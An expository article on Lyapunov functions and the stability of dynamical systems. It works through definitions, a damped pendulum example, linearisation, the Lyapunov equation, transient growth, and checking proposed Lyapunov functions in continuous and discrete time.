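# Lyapunov functions: testing the stability of dynamical systems, and the equations the test needs

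## What a stability claim says and what must be written down first

A Lyapunov function is a quantity that depends on a system's current state, takes its lowest value where the system rests, and never increases while the system runs. Finding one proves that the system stays near its resting state after a small disturbance. If the quantity strictly decreases everywhere nearby except at the resting state, the system also returns to rest. Neither proof requires solving the system's equations, which is useful because most equations of motion have no solution that can be written as a formula. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov (1857–1918) published the method in 1892. Hatvani (2019), in *Aleksandr Lyapunov, the man who created the modern theory of stability*, calls it the most general and effective tool of stability theory, with applications in engineering, biology and economics.

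The method needs the equations and an exact statement of what one wants to prove about them. "Stable" can refer to several different properties, so the definitions come first. In *Stability, as told by its developers*, Loria and Panteley (2017) complain that confusion about the basic concepts has built up over the years, partly because authors cite one another's paraphrases instead of the originals.

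### State, rule and equilibrium

Take a pendulum with friction: a weight on a rigid rod, free to swing all the way round. Its *state* is the list of numbers that, together with the rule of change, fixes what the pendulum does next. The angle alone is not enough, because a pendulum that hangs still and one that sweeps through the lowest point at speed have the same angle and different futures. Two numbers do suffice: the angle x1, in radians from the hanging position, and the angular velocity x2. The *dynamic equations*, the rule for how the state changes, are

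x1' = x2

x2' = −sin(x1) − 0.5 x2

where the prime means rate of change over time. The first line only defines angular velocity. In the second, gravity pulls the weight back towards the bottom and friction opposes the motion. The lecture slides *Stability Analysis* give the same equations with the physical constants left in (gravity over rod length in front of the sine, friction over mass in front of the velocity). The version here sets the first ratio to 1 and the second to 0.5. For a general system one writes x' = f(x), where x is the whole list.

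Other systems move in steps, following the rule x(t+1) = F(x(t)). For example, a computer program that simulates the pendulum in time steps of 0.1 replaces x1 with x1 + 0.1 x2, and x2 with x2 + 0.1 (−sin(x1) − 0.5 x2), at each step. Strictly, this is a different system from the pendulum, which will matter below.

A *trajectory* is the path of states that the rule produces from one starting state. If f is smooth (continuously differentiable), each starting state has exactly one trajectory, and a small change in the starting state changes the trajectory only slightly over any fixed length of time (Boisgérault, 2022, *Asymptotic Stability for Humans*).

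An *equilibrium* is a state that the rule leaves unchanged, which means f(x) = 0 in continuous time and F(x) = x in discrete time. For the pendulum this requires x2 = 0 and sin(x1) = 0, so x1 is a whole multiple of π. These states correspond to two physical positions, hanging at (0, 0) and balanced upright at (π, 0). Both are equilibria, since even an upright pendulum would stay up forever if perfectly balanced, but they differ in what happens to nearby states.

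### The definitions

Write p for an equilibrium and |x − p| for the distance of a state from it.

The equilibrium p is *stable* if trajectories that start close enough to it stay as close as one likes for all time. Formally, for every tolerance ε > 0 there is a starting distance δ > 0 such that |x(0) − p| < δ implies |x(t) − p| < ε for all t ≥ 0. The choice of δ may depend on ε but not on t.

An equilibrium is *unstable* if it is not stable. This requires only that, for some fixed ε, every neighbourhood of the equilibrium contains at least one start from which the system moves farther than ε away. A pendulum's upright position is unstable even though a few nearby starts do not lead to a fall. If the pendulum leans slightly and moves back at exactly the right speed, it approaches the upright position forever. Almost all other nearby starts lead to a fall, so no δ works for ε = 1.

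The point p is *asymptotically stable* if it is stable and trajectories that start nearby converge to p. The convergence condition means there is a b > 0 such that |x(0) − p| < b implies |x(t) − p| → 0 as t → ∞.

*Exponentially stable* adds a guaranteed rate. There are positive numbers a, b and c such that, whenever |x(0) − p| < b,

|x(t) − p| ≤ c |x(0) − p| exp(−a t) for all t ≥ 0.

One of Boisgérault's examples, x1' = −2 x1 + x2 with x2' = −2 x2 + x1, satisfies this at the origin with c = 2 and a = 1 from every starting point. The hanging pendulum satisfies it too. Its small swings shrink roughly like exp(−0.25 t), a rate that comes from the eigenvalues of the linearised equations. Convergence can be much slower. Started at 1, the system x' = −x^3 follows x(t) = 1/√(1 + 2t) and takes about 5,000 time units to reach 0.01, while x' = −x takes 4.6. Both systems are asymptotically stable at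 zero, but only x' = −x is exponentially stable.

The *region of attraction* of p is the set of all starting states from which trajectories converge to p. It can end abruptly. The course notes *Stability and attractors* use the example x' = x(1 − x), which has equilibria at 0 and 1. A trajectory starting at 0.0001 converges to 1, but one starting at −0.0001 goes to minus infinity. The equilibrium at 1 is still asymptotically stable, because the definition only concerns starting states within some distance b, which may be tiny. An asymptotically stable equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable when its region of attraction is the whole state space. The hanging equilibrium of a damped pendulum is not, because a pendulum balanced exactly upright stays upright.

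The same definitions apply in discrete time, where t counts steps and r^t, for some r between 0 and 1, replaces exp(−a t).

### Staying near without converging, and converging without staying near

Without friction, x2' = −sin(x1), and a pendulum released at rest from an angle of 0.1 swings between 0.1 and −0.1 forever. The hanging equilibrium is still stable, since conservation of energy shows that δ = ε/2 is small enough for every ε up to π. It is not asymptotically stable, because no disturbance dies out.

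The reverse case is stranger. It looks as though an equilibrium that draws in every trajectory must at least be stable, and this is false. R. E. Vinograd published a counterexample in 1957, which Boisgérault writes out:

x1' = (x1^2 (x2 − x1) + x2^5) / D

x2' = x2^2 (x2 − 2 x1) / D

with D = (x1^2 + x2^2)(1 + (x1^2 + x2^2)^2), and with both rates set to zero at the origin, where the fractions have no value. The origin is the only equilibrium and every trajectory tends to it.

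From a start on the horizontal axis the trajectory runs straight in, since there x2' = 0 and x1' = −x1/(1 + x1^4). Now start on the vertical axis instead, at (0, h) with h positive and tiny. There x2' = x2/(1 + x2^4), which is positive, so the trajectory climbs away from the origin. Because of the factor x2 − 2 x1, the climb can stop only when x1 reaches half of x2. Write u for the ratio x1/x2. Differentiating it and substituting the two equations gives

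u' = (x2^2 / D)(x2^2 − u + 3u^2 − u^3).

At u = 0.18 the second bracket is negative as long as x2 is below 0.29, so the ratio cannot exceed 0.18, let alone reach 0.5, until the trajectory has climbed to a height of 0.29. The argument does not depend on the size of h, so the trajectory reaches this height however small h is. No δ therefore works for ε = 0.29, and the origin is unstable, even though each of these trajectories later returns to it.

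The climb takes longer for smaller h. It lasts at least ln(0.29/h) time units, which is about 6 for h = 0.001 and 19 for h = 10^−9. Convergence here is weak in the sense that every trajectory eventually settles near the origin, but there is no time by which all trajectories starting in a disc have done so. *Stability and attractors* describes a flow with the same problem. Boisgérault's definition of asymptotic stability rules it out by requiring that a small ball of starting points shrink onto the equilibrium as a whole.

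Other systems behave like Vinograd's. Koshiba (1967), in *An Example of Differential Equation such that Every Solution is Asymptotically Vanishing*, constructed one and credited earlier examples to Cesari and Vinograd. He noted that such systems are unfamiliar because most people get their intuitions from homogeneous linear equations, where stability follows if all solutions are bounded. Bondarev (2022), in *An Example of Contrasting Combination to Stability and Instability Properties*, went further with systems in which every nonzero solution tends to zero but first travels out to a fixed distance. An engineer who checked only that disturbances eventually die out would judge all of these systems stable.

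### Why simulation does not settle the question

Simulating a system from many starting points can't establish that it is stable, and one reason is that every run stops. The system x' = x is unstable at zero, yet for any stopping time T, solutions that start within ε exp(−T) of zero stay within ε until T. With T = 20 and ε = 1, that means starting within two billionths of zero. Every smooth system has this property over a fixed time, called continuous dependence on the starting point. It is compatible with instability because the required starting distance δ may shrink to zero as T grows.

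Slow instabilities are easy to miss in the same way. Changing the pendulum's friction term from −0.5 x2 to +0.0001 x2 makes the friction slightly negative, so small swings grow like exp(0.00005 t). By t = 100 they have grown by half a per cent, too little to see on a plot, and they take about 14,000 time units to double.

Testing only finitely many starting states can also miss exceptions. The states from which the damped pendulum approaches the upright balance point form curves in the plane of states. Because curves have no area, a random sample will miss them. Every sampled run then ends with the pendulum hanging, perhaps after a full turn or two, which wrongly suggests that every start leads there. In Vinograd's system, a test that used only starts on the horizontal axis would not reveal the instability.

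The program can also introduce errors of its own. Suppose the step rule above is applied to the frictionless pendulum with steps of 0.1. For small swings, where sin(x1) is nearly x1, each step multiplies the distance from the hanging state by √1.01, so the swing doubles in about 139 steps, or a little over two full oscillations. The pendulum's stable equilibrium becomes unstable in the program because the program runs a map F that only approximates the flow of f. Better numerical schemes reduce this error, but a simulation that uses them is still the same kind of evidence.

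Simulation cannot prove stability, because stability compares solutions over infinite intervals. Hatvani concludes that numerical methods cannot be applied, which seems too strong as a claim about computers in general, since a program can also check an inequality over a whole region of states. Simulation can also refute some claims. One trustworthy run that starts inside a claimed region of attraction and settles somewhere else is enough to disprove the claim.

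### Lyapunov's thesis of 1892

According to Hatvani, there was no exact definition of stability before Lyapunov, only a collection of results about particular mechanical systems. Lyapunov supplied the definition in his doctoral thesis, which the Kharkov Mathematical Society printed in 1892 and which he defended in Moscow that September. He revised the French translation himself, and it appeared as *Problème général de la stabilité du mouvement* under the French spelling of his name, Liapounoff (1907).

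In his preface, Liapounoff objected to the usual practice of the time, in which writers such as Thomson and Tait dropped every term above the first order and studied the linear equations that remained. He argued that nothing justifies this in advance, because it replaces the problem with another that may have no connection to it. Some authors, including Routh, recognized the difficulty and added second and further approximations. But these generally just describe the motion more accurately over a limited interval of time, so they give no new grounds for a conclusion about stability. Rerunning a simulation with a finer step has the same limitation. Liapounoff set out to find when the linear equations do determine stability, and to provide methods for at least some of the cases where they don't.

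Lyapunov sorted the available procedures into two groups. His "first method" covers procedures that work through the solutions of the equations, usually as infinite series whose leading term comes from the linearised equations. His "second method" covers procedures that do not use solutions. They look for a function of the state, and possibly of time, whose rate of change, calculated from the equations, meets certain conditions. The term "first method" was later used more narrowly. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Lyapunov stability theory* bases it on the theorem about linearised equations, and the course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call that approach "indirect" and the second method "direct".

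The second method came out of mechanics. Lagrange had stated that a system which conserves energy is stable wherever its potential energy has a minimum, and Dirichlet found a simple general proof. According to Hatvani, Lyapunov discovered that Dirichlet's proof works for any system of differential equations, provided one can find a function that, like energy, does not increase. One computes the function's rate of change by substituting f(x) for the unknown velocity x', so one doesn't need to know the trajectory.

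### What to fix before a test

Whichever method one uses, five things have to be on paper first.

1. The state, including which quantities count when one measures closeness. Liapounoff defined stability only with respect to chosen quantities, and his own example shows why. A body on a circular orbit round an attracting centre is stable with respect to its radius and its speed, and unstable with respect to its rectangular coordinates. A slightly wider orbit takes slightly longer, so a disturbed body falls further and further behind the undisturbed one until the two are on opposite sides of the centre, at almost the same radius throughout.

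2. The rule, f or F, with its constants. At friction 0.5 the hanging pendulum is asymptotically stable, at 0 it is merely stable, and at −0.0001 it is unstable.

3. The equilibrium, or else a target set. Some systems settle into a repeating motion instead of a resting state. *Stability and attractors* gives one whose only equilibrium is unstable while the circle of radius 1 around it draws in nearby trajectories. The definitions still work if one replaces the distance to p by the distance to the set.

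4. The region of starting states that the claim covers. "Close enough" is a legitimate answer, though a weak one, since it leaves open how close.

5. The kind of stability: stable, asymptotically stable, or exponentially stable with a stated rate.

For the pendulum x1' = x2, x2' = −sin(x1) − 0.5 x2, a claim with all five in place is that the state (0, 0) is asymptotically stable, with closeness measured in both angle and velocity, and that its region of attraction contains every starting state with x1 and x2 between −1 and 1.

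## Testing an equilibrium with the linearised equations

Liapounoff did not want the higher-order terms dropped without examination. Close to an equilibrium they usually don't affect stability, and one can check when this is true, so linearisation is the natural first test. With some extra work it also produces a Lyapunov function, which gives a region of starting states from which the system is certain to return to the equilibrium.

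### The procedure and its verdicts

Let p be an equilibrium of x' = f(x), and write z = x − p for the displacement from it. Because f(p) = 0, the displacement obeys

z' = A z + h(z).

Here A is the *Jacobian* at p, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of the i-th component of f with respect to xj. The remainder h(z) is of higher order, meaning that |h(z)|/|z| tends to zero as z does. Dropping h(z) gives the linearised equations z' = A z.

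The next step is to compute the eigenvalues of A, the numbers λ (possibly complex) for which A v = λ v for some nonzero vector v. A continuous-time linear system started at v follows exp(λt) v, so the real part of λ is the rate of growth or decay, and the imaginary part is the frequency of oscillation. In a map, each step multiplies v by λ, so the state grows if the absolute value of λ is above 1 and decays if it is below 1. Megretski (2003), in *Local Behavior at Eqilibria*, proves the continuous-time stability results, which he attributes to Lyapunov, and states their counterparts for maps.

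| Verdict on the equilibrium | Continuous time | Discrete time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exponentially stable | every real part is below 0 | every absolute value is below 1 |
| Unstable | some real part is above 0 | some absolute value is above 1 |
| Undecided | the largest real part is exactly 0 | the largest absolute value is exactly 1 |

For the pendulum with friction 0.5, the Jacobian at angle x1 is [[0, 1], [−cos(x1), −0.5]], where each inner bracket is a row. In the hanging position, cos(x1) = 1 and the eigenvalues are −0.25 ± 0.97i, so the equilibrium is exponentially stable. In the upright position, cos(x1) = −1 and the eigenvalues are 0.78 and −1.28, so the equilibrium is unstable. The eigenvector for −1.28 is (1, −1.28), so a pendulum leaning slightly from upright creeps back to balance if it moves toward upright at exactly the right speed, which is about 1.28 times the lean per unit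 of time.

With the friction at −0.0001, the eigenvalues at the hanging position have real part +0.00005. This one-line calculation shows a slow instability that a simulation can miss.

The discrete-time column applies to the simulation program. With a time step s, the program's Jacobian at the hanging position is I + sA, where I is the identity matrix, and both eigenvalues have squared absolute value 1 − 0.5s + s^2. At s = 0.1 this is 0.96, so the hanging position is stable in the simulation, as it is for the real pendulum. At any step above 0.5 it exceeds 1, and the simulated pendulum swings wider and wider instead of coming to rest like the real one.

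The test needs an equilibrium and the first derivatives there, and nothing else about f. (The Jacobian can still be a large object. A state of a million numbers, which a large neural network may have, gives a matrix of a trillion entries.) There is one technical condition, which is that h really is small compared with z. Continuous derivatives near p are enough for this, but the mere existence of partial derivatives is not. Megretski's counterexample is

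f(x) = x (a − b)/(a + b), with a = x1^2 x2^2 and b = (x1^2 − x2^2)^2,

and f(0) = 0. On the coordinate axes a = 0, so f(x) = −x, and the Jacobian at the origin is minus the identity with both eigenvalues at −1. On the diagonals b = 0, so f(x) = x, and trajectories there run straight away from the origin.

When f is continuously differentiable and no eigenvalue has real part zero, the linearised equations determine the pattern of trajectories near p as well as whether p is stable. The Hartman–Grobman theorem, which the course text *Continuous-Time Dynamical Systems* states and proves, gives a continuous and invertible change of coordinates near p that turns the trajectories of the full system into those of the linear one.

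But the region "near p" can be very small. The systems x' = −x and x' = −x + 1,000,000 x^3 have the same Jacobian at zero, and hence the same eigenvalue, −1, so no calculation that uses only the Jacobian there can distinguish them. Yet the region of attraction is the whole line for the first system and only the interval between −0.001 and 0.001 for the second. To find the region, one has to take h into account, and a Lyapunov function is the tool for doing so.

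### The Lyapunov equation

For a linear system x' = A x, it is enough to look among quadratic functions V(x) = x^T P x, where P is a symmetric matrix and x^T is the state written as a row. In two dimensions, with P = [[a, b], [b, c]], this is just a x1^2 + 2b x1 x2 + c x2^2. The product rule gives its rate of change along trajectories:

V' = (Ax)^T P x + x^T P (Ax) = x^T (A^T P + P A) x.

So if P solves

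A^T P + P A = −Q,

then V' = −x^T Q x. This is the *Lyapunov equation*. A symmetric matrix is *positive definite* if x^T P x > 0 for every nonzero x. If P is positive definite, V has its lowest value, zero, at the origin and nowhere else. If Q is positive definite too, V falls everywhere except at the origin, so V is a Lyapunov function and the origin is asymptotically stable.

The equation also gives a rate. Write λmin and λmax for the smallest and largest eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix. Since x^T Q x ≥ λmin(Q) |x|^2 and x^T P x ≤ λmax(P) |x|^2,

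V' ≤ −(λmin(Q)/λmax(P)) V,

so V decays at least exponentially, and the distance to the origin does as well.

One chooses Q and solves for P. Going the other way often fails. For the hanging pendulum, the obvious guess P = I makes V the squared distance and gives V' = −x2^2, which is zero whenever the velocity is zero, so V does not fall everywhere. Starting from Q avoids this problem, because when all eigenvalues of A have negative real parts, every positive definite Q yields exactly one P, and that P is positive definite. Al Hokayem and Gallestey (2015), in the course notes *Lyapunov Stability Theory*, prove it by writing the solution down:

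P = ∫ exp(A^T t) Q exp(At) dt, taken from t = 0 to infinity.

Substituting this into A^T P + P A gives the integral of the derivative of exp(A^T t) Q exp(At), which equals the value at infinity (zero) minus the value at t = 0 (Q), or −Q. For uniqueness, suppose two solutions differ by D. Then A^T D + D A = 0, so exp(A^T t) D exp(At) is constant in time. It equals D at t = 0 and tends to zero, so D is zero.

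The integral gives z^T P z as the total of x^T Q x accumulated over time as the trajectory runs from z to the origin (lecture slides from KTH, 2011). With Q = I, this is the squared distance from the origin, integrated over all future time. V falls along the trajectory because less of this total remains to be accumulated.

Conversely, if some positive definite Q has a positive definite solution P, then V proves stability, so the eigenvalues all have negative real parts. Instead of computing the eigenvalues, one can therefore solve n(n + 1)/2 linear equations for the entries of P, where n is the length of the state. For a linear map x(t+1) = F x(t), where F is now a matrix, the same reasoning applied to V(Fx) − V(x) gives F^T P F − P = −Q, and a sum over steps replaces the integral.

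### The hanging pendulum worked through

With A = [[0, 1], [−1, −0.5]], Q = I and P = [[a, b], [b, c]], the Lyapunov equation comes down to three equations, one for each distinct entry:

−2b = −1

a − 0.5b − c = 0

2b − c = −1

The first gives b = 0.5, the third c = 2, and the second a = 2.25. So P = [[2.25, 0.5], [0.5, 2]] and

V = 2.25 x1^2 + x1 x2 + 2 x2^2.

P is positive definite, since its top-left entry and its determinant, 4.25, are both positive. Its eigenvalues are about 1.61 and 2.64. For the linearised pendulum, V' is exactly −x1^2 − x2^2.

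The real pendulum has −sin(x1) where the linearised one has −x1, so its second equation contains an additional r = x1 − sin(x1). This changes the rate of V to

V' = −|x|^2 + (x1 + 4 x2) r.

Two standard bounds deal with the new term. The size of r is at most |x1|^3/6, and |x1 + 4 x2| is at most √17 |x|. Therefore

V' ≤ −|x|^2 (1 − √17 |x|^2/6),

which is negative for every nonzero state with |x| below √(6/√17), or about 1.206.

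The general proof of the eigenvalue test uses the same approach. The LibreTexts chapter *Lypanunov's Indirect Method* shows that V falls wherever |h(x)|/|x| is less than λmin(Q)/(2 λmax(P)). This condition always holds close enough to the equilibrium, because |h(x)|/|x| tends to zero there. For the pendulum, this bound gives a radius of only 1.07. The calculation above reaches 1.206 because it uses the fact that the remainder enters only the second equation.

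V falls inside the disc of radius 1.206, but this does not make the disc a region of attraction. The distance |x| may still rise for a while, and the bound no longer covers a trajectory that leaves the disc. A trajectory cannot leave a *sublevel set*, the set of all states where V is at most some number c, if V does not increase there. *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry, 2025) gives the geometric reason, which is that the arrows f(x) never point out of such a set. We therefore look for the largest sublevel set that fits in the disc. Since V ≥ 1.61 |x|^2, any state with V below 1.61 × 1.206^2, about 2.34, lies inside the disc. Every trajectory that starts with x^T P x below 2.34 stays below it and converges to the hanging position. This includes any release from rest at an angle of up to about 1.02 radians, or 58 degrees.

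This does not establish the earlier claim that the region of attraction contains every state with x1 and x2 between −1 and 1. V is 5.25 at the corner (1, 1), and the square that fits has x1 and x2 between −0.66 and 0.66.

The fault is in the rounding, and the same P proves the claim. For a fixed nonzero angle x1, V' is a quadratic in x2, and it is negative for every x2 if r/x1 is below (√17 − 1)/8, about 0.390. This holds for all nonzero angles between −1.636 and 1.636. (At x1 = 0, V' is −x2^2.) The largest angle on the curve V = c is √(2c/4.25), so the sublevel set stays within those angles for any c up to 5.68. At c = 5.68 the set contains all four corners of the square and, because it is convex, the whole square. The problem solutions from MIT (2003) use a function built from the pendulum's energy, and it covers a still larger region.

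### When the eigenvalues do not decide

The table has an undecided row because systems with the same linearisation can differ in stability. Both x' = −x^3 and x' = x^3 have derivative zero at the origin, so both have the linearisation x' = 0, in which nothing moves. With V = x^4/4, Al Hokayem and Gallestey find V' = −x^6 for the first equation, so its origin is asymptotically stable from every starting point. The origin of the second is unstable. Its solution starting at 0.1 is 1/√(100 − 2t), which reaches infinity at t = 50. In discrete time, the maps x(t+1) = x(t) − x(t)^3 and x(t+1) = x(t) + x(t)^3 both have derivative 1 at the origin, which is asymptotically stable for the first map and unstable for the second.

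According to the lecture slides *Exponential Stability & Region of Attraction*, the origin is exponentially stable if and only if all eigenvalues of the linearisation have negative real parts. An eigenvalue with zero real part therefore rules out exponential stability, whatever the higher-order terms are. The slow convergence of x' = −x^3 is typical of such cases.

Linearisation also can't establish whether the frictionless pendulum is stable at the bottom, where the eigenvalues are ±i. Conservation of energy makes this equilibrium stable, but adding a small cubic friction term, positive or negative, would not change the linearisation.

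A linearisation can be unstable while the full system is stable, as LibreTexts notes. One example is x1' = x2, x2' = −x1^3. Solutions of its linearisation, x1' = x2 and x2' = 0, can drift away at constant speed. The full system conserves x2^2/2 + x1^4/4, so a solution that starts near the origin stays near it.

With several variables, some directions may decay while others are on the borderline. It is tempting to set the decaying variables to zero and study the rest, and this can give the wrong answer. Megretski works through an example from Sastry:

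x1' = −x1 + k x2^2

x2' = x1 x2

The eigenvalues at the origin are −1 and 0. While x2 is nonzero, x1 settles close to k x2^2 rather than decaying to zero, so setting x1 = 0 in the second equation would wrongly suggest that x2 stays constant. Substituting k x2^2 for x1 instead gives x2' ≈ k x2^3, so the origin is asymptotically stable for negative k and unstable for positive k. The curve on which x1 settles is a *centre manifold*. By the centre manifold theorem, the full system is stable, asymptotically stable or unstable exactly when the reduced equation on the curve is, which justifies the substitution. One needs the curve only accurately enough to find the first term that determines stability.

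### Growth before decay

Eigenvalues with negative real parts describe the long run. In the short run a stable linear system can move a long way from the origin. Take A = [[−1, 100], [0, −2]], whose eigenvalues are −1 and −2. At x = (1, 1) the velocity is (99, −2), so |x|^2, which is 2, is rising at a rate of 194. The solution is

x1 = 101 exp(−t) − 100 exp(−2t), x2 = exp(−2t).

The distance from the origin rises from 1.41 to 25.5 at about t = 0.68 and does not fall back to 1.41 until about t = 4.3.

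The cause is that the eigenvectors, (1, 0) and (−100, 1), lie along lines only 0.6 degrees apart. The start (1, 1) is 101 times the first plus the second, a sum of two long vectors that almost cancel. The second decays at twice the rate of the first, so it soon leaves most of the first uncancelled. *Beyond Normal Modes*, a textbook chapter, notes that transient growth requires eigenvectors that are not orthogonal. A real matrix with orthogonal eigenvectors, called *normal*, satisfies A A^T = A^T A, which is easy to check.

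If the largest eigenvalue of (A + A^T)/2 is positive, some starting vector grows at first. Here that eigenvalue is 48.5. *Nonnormality and pseudospectra* (Trefethen, 2018) gives a lower bound on the total growth. For any positive number s, let K be s times the norm of the inverse of sI − A, where the norm is the largest factor by which that inverse can stretch a vector. If K exceeds 1, some starting vector grows by a factor of at least K. For this A, s = √2 gives K of about 17, and the true maximum is 25.

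|x|^2 is not a Lyapunov function for this system, but the Lyapunov equation still gives one. With Q = I the solution is P = [[0.5, 16.67], [16.67, 833.58]], and x^T P x falls throughout the excursion. Its sublevel sets are ellipses about 70 times longer than they are wide. The largest eigenvalue of P is 834, so if the system also has a nonlinear remainder h, the general bound requires h to stay below 0.06 per cent of |x|, whereas 19 per cent was small enough for the pendulum.

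Trefethen, Trefethen and colleagues (1993), in *Hydrodynamic Stability Without Eigenvalues*, measured how this can affect a region of attraction. They divided every entry of the same matrix by 100, which only slows the system down, and added a quadratic term that rotates the state without changing its length, so the term supplies no energy. Although the origin is exponentially stable, states starting in the direction (0, 1) returned to it only if their initial length was below 6.58 × 10^−6. Above that length, linear growth makes the state large enough for the rotation to turn part of it back into the direction that grows, giving it a larger component there than it had at the start. Repeating the pendulum calculation with P for this system guarantees return only for initial lengths below about 8.5 × 10^−8 in the direction (0, 1), a correct bound but nearly 80 times too small.

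For fluid flow between two fixed plates, the eigenvalues of the linearised equations predict instability from a Reynolds number (speed relative to viscosity, in dimensionless form) of 5772, but experimenters see turbulence from about 1000. When the plates slide past each other, the eigenvalues predict stability at every speed, but turbulence appears from a Reynolds number of about 350. At that value, under the linearised equations, some disturbances grow about twelvefold before they die out. Kelvin suggested in 1887 that such flows are stable at any viscosity, within limits that narrow as the viscosity falls. Trefethen and colleagues conjectured that the flows become turbulent much as their two-variable model escapes from the origin, with a threshold that shrinks faster than the Reynolds number rises.

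## Checking a proposed Lyapunov function

The quadratic function from the Lyapunov equation decreases near the equilibrium by construction. Other candidates, which come from physics, guesswork or a computer search, need checking. The check is the same for every candidate, and it often covers a far larger region than the linearised equations do.

### The theorem as a checklist

Let p be an equilibrium of x' = f(x), D an open region containing p, and V a continuously differentiable function on D.

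1. Check that V(p) = 0 and that V(x) > 0 at every other state in D.

2. Compute the rate of change of V along trajectories, V'(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x). Here ∇V is the gradient, the list of partial derivatives of V, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. If V' ≤ 0 throughout D, then p is stable.

3. If V' < 0 at every state in D except p, then p is asymptotically stable.

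4. To get a region of attraction, choose a number c such that the connected piece of the sublevel set V ≤ c around p is closed and bounded and lies inside D. If V' < 0 everywhere in the piece except at p, every trajectory that starts there converges to p.

5. For a global claim, D must be the whole state space, and V must also be *radially unbounded*, which means that V(x) grows without limit as |x| does. Every sublevel set is then bounded.

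Lyapunov stated the conclusions in items 2 and 3 in his 1892 monograph, and *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* (Kellett, 2015) quotes them. Barbashin and Krasovskii added the condition for global claims in 1952.

A check can be very short. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, take the system x1' = −x1 + 4 x2, x2' = −x1 − x2^3 and the candidate V = x1^2 + 4 x2^2. The gradient is (2 x1, 8 x2), so

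V' = 2 x1 (−x1 + 4 x2) + 8 x2 (−x1 − x2^3) = −2 x1^2 − 8 x2^4.

The factor 4 in V makes the two x1 x2 terms cancel. V' is negative everywhere except at the origin and V is radially unbounded, so every trajectory converges to the origin. Linearisation would have shown convergence only from some neighbourhood of the origin, without giving its size.

### The proof

For any tolerance ε small enough that the closed ball of radius ε around p lies in D, V has a smallest value m > 0 on the surface of this ball, because V is continuous and positive there. Since V(p) = 0, continuity gives a smaller ball, of radius δ, on which V < m. Along a trajectory that starts in the smaller ball, V starts below m and never rises, so the trajectory cannot reach the surface of the larger ball, where V is at least m. The trajectory therefore stays within ε of p, which makes p stable.

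Lecture slides from LTH, the engineering faculty at Lund University, describe the decrease condition geometrically. The gradient of V points outward across each contour, and where V' < 0, the velocity f(x) makes an obtuse angle with the gradient.

To prove convergence, suppose V' < 0 away from p. V falls along the trajectory and cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit L ≥ 0. If L were positive, the trajectory could never enter the small ball around p on which V < L, so it would stay in the shell between that ball and the ball of radius ε. The shell is closed and bounded, so V' has a largest value −k < 0 on it. V would then fall at a rate of at least k forever and be below zero after time V(x(0))/k, which is impossible. So L = 0. Since V has a positive minimum on every shell around p, it can tend to zero only if the state tends to p. The same argument, with the piece from item 4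 in place of the larger ball, gives the region of attraction.

The proof gives no rate of convergence, and even if V decays at a known rate, the state may converge at a different one. For x' = −x^3, the slowly converging system from the first section, the function V = exp(−1/x^2), with V(0) = 0, satisfies V' = −2V, so V decays exponentially while x does not. Kellett notes that one can always rescale a strictly decreasing Lyapunov function so that it decays exponentially. Exponential decay of V implies exponential stability if V also lies between two positive multiples of |x − p|^2.

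### Where the equations enter

The rule f appears in the checklist only through V' = ∇V · f. Without it, a proposed V proves nothing. Take the pendulum's energy,

V = 1 − cos(x1) + x2^2/2,

where the first part is potential energy and the second kinetic. With friction −b x2 in the second equation, V' works out as −b x2^2. The same V is therefore a Lyapunov function at b = 0.5 and at b = 0, but not at b = −0.0001, where the energy rises whenever the pendulum moves.

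Unlike the linearisation test, the direct method uses f at every state in D, but it often needs only the sign of ∇V · f. If the friction is an unknown function g(x2) with the same sign as x2, then V' = −x2 g(x2) ≤ 0, so the hanging position is stable for any such g.

A strict decrease also allows for some error in f. If V' ≤ −k on a shell and the gradient of V there has length at most G, then V still decreases on the shell when the true velocity differs from f by less than k/G. The permitted error shrinks closer to p, because V' is zero at p. A small constant error in f may therefore move the resting state slightly, while trajectories from farther out still come close to it.

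### The decrease condition in discrete time

For a map x(t+1) = F(x(t)), the decrease condition compares V at the next state with V at the present one:

V(F(x)) − V(x) ≤ 0 for stability, and < 0 away from p for asymptotic stability.

The discrete-time test involves no derivative of V, so V only needs to be continuous. One has to evaluate V at F(x) itself, because the gradient times the displacement F(x) − x only approximates the change in V. For the simulated pendulum from the first section, with friction 0.5 and steps of 0.1, the gradient of the energy times the displacement is −0.05 x2^2, which is never positive. But one step from (x1, 0) leads to (x1, −0.1 sin(x1)) and raises the energy by 0.005 sin(x1)^2, so the energy is not a Lyapunov function for the simulation, although it is one for the pendulum itself.

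A second difference is that a continuous-time trajectory has to cross the surface of a ball to leave it, whereas a map can jump past the surface in one step. In *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018) infer that trajectories stay inside a sublevel set near p because V does not rise. That condition is not enough by itself. Let F(x) = 2/x for x ≠ 0 and F(0) = 0, and let V = x^2/(1 + x^4), which is zero only at the origin. From x = 0.01 the map jumps to 200, and V falls from 0.0001 to 0.000025. V falls from every nonzero state between −1.4 and 1.4, but the origin is unstable.

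The proof works if F is continuous, which Bof and colleagues assume. Let K be the connected piece of V ≤ c that contains p. Since F is continuous, it sends K to a connected set, which contains p because F(p) = p. V is at most c on this set, so the set lies in K. The map 2/x sends some points outside K because it is discontinuous at zero.

### The damped pendulum and LaSalle's principle

For the pendulum with friction 0.5, the gradient of the energy is (sin(x1), x2), so

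V' = sin(x1) x2 + x2 (−sin(x1) − 0.5 x2) = −0.5 x2^2.

This is never positive, which proves that the hanging position is stable. But it is zero at every state with x2 = 0, including the top of each swing, so item 3 of the checklist does not apply. The pendulum loses no energy at the instant it stands still, but it starts moving again at once unless it is at an equilibrium.

LaSalle's invariance principle makes this reasoning exact. Let K be a closed and bounded set that no trajectory leaves, and suppose V' ≤ 0 on K. Let E be the set of states in K where V' = 0, and let M be the largest part of E in which trajectories can stay forever. Then every trajectory that starts in K approaches M. Along such a trajectory V never increases, and V is bounded below on K, so it tends to some limit L. The trajectory repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to certain limit states, and V = L at each of them. A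 trajectory that starts at a limit state passes only through limit states, so V is constant along it and V' = 0 there, which means that the limit states all lie in M. Barbashin and Krasovskii published a special case in 1952, and Krasovskii published the general result in 1959. LaSalle reached it independently in 1960.

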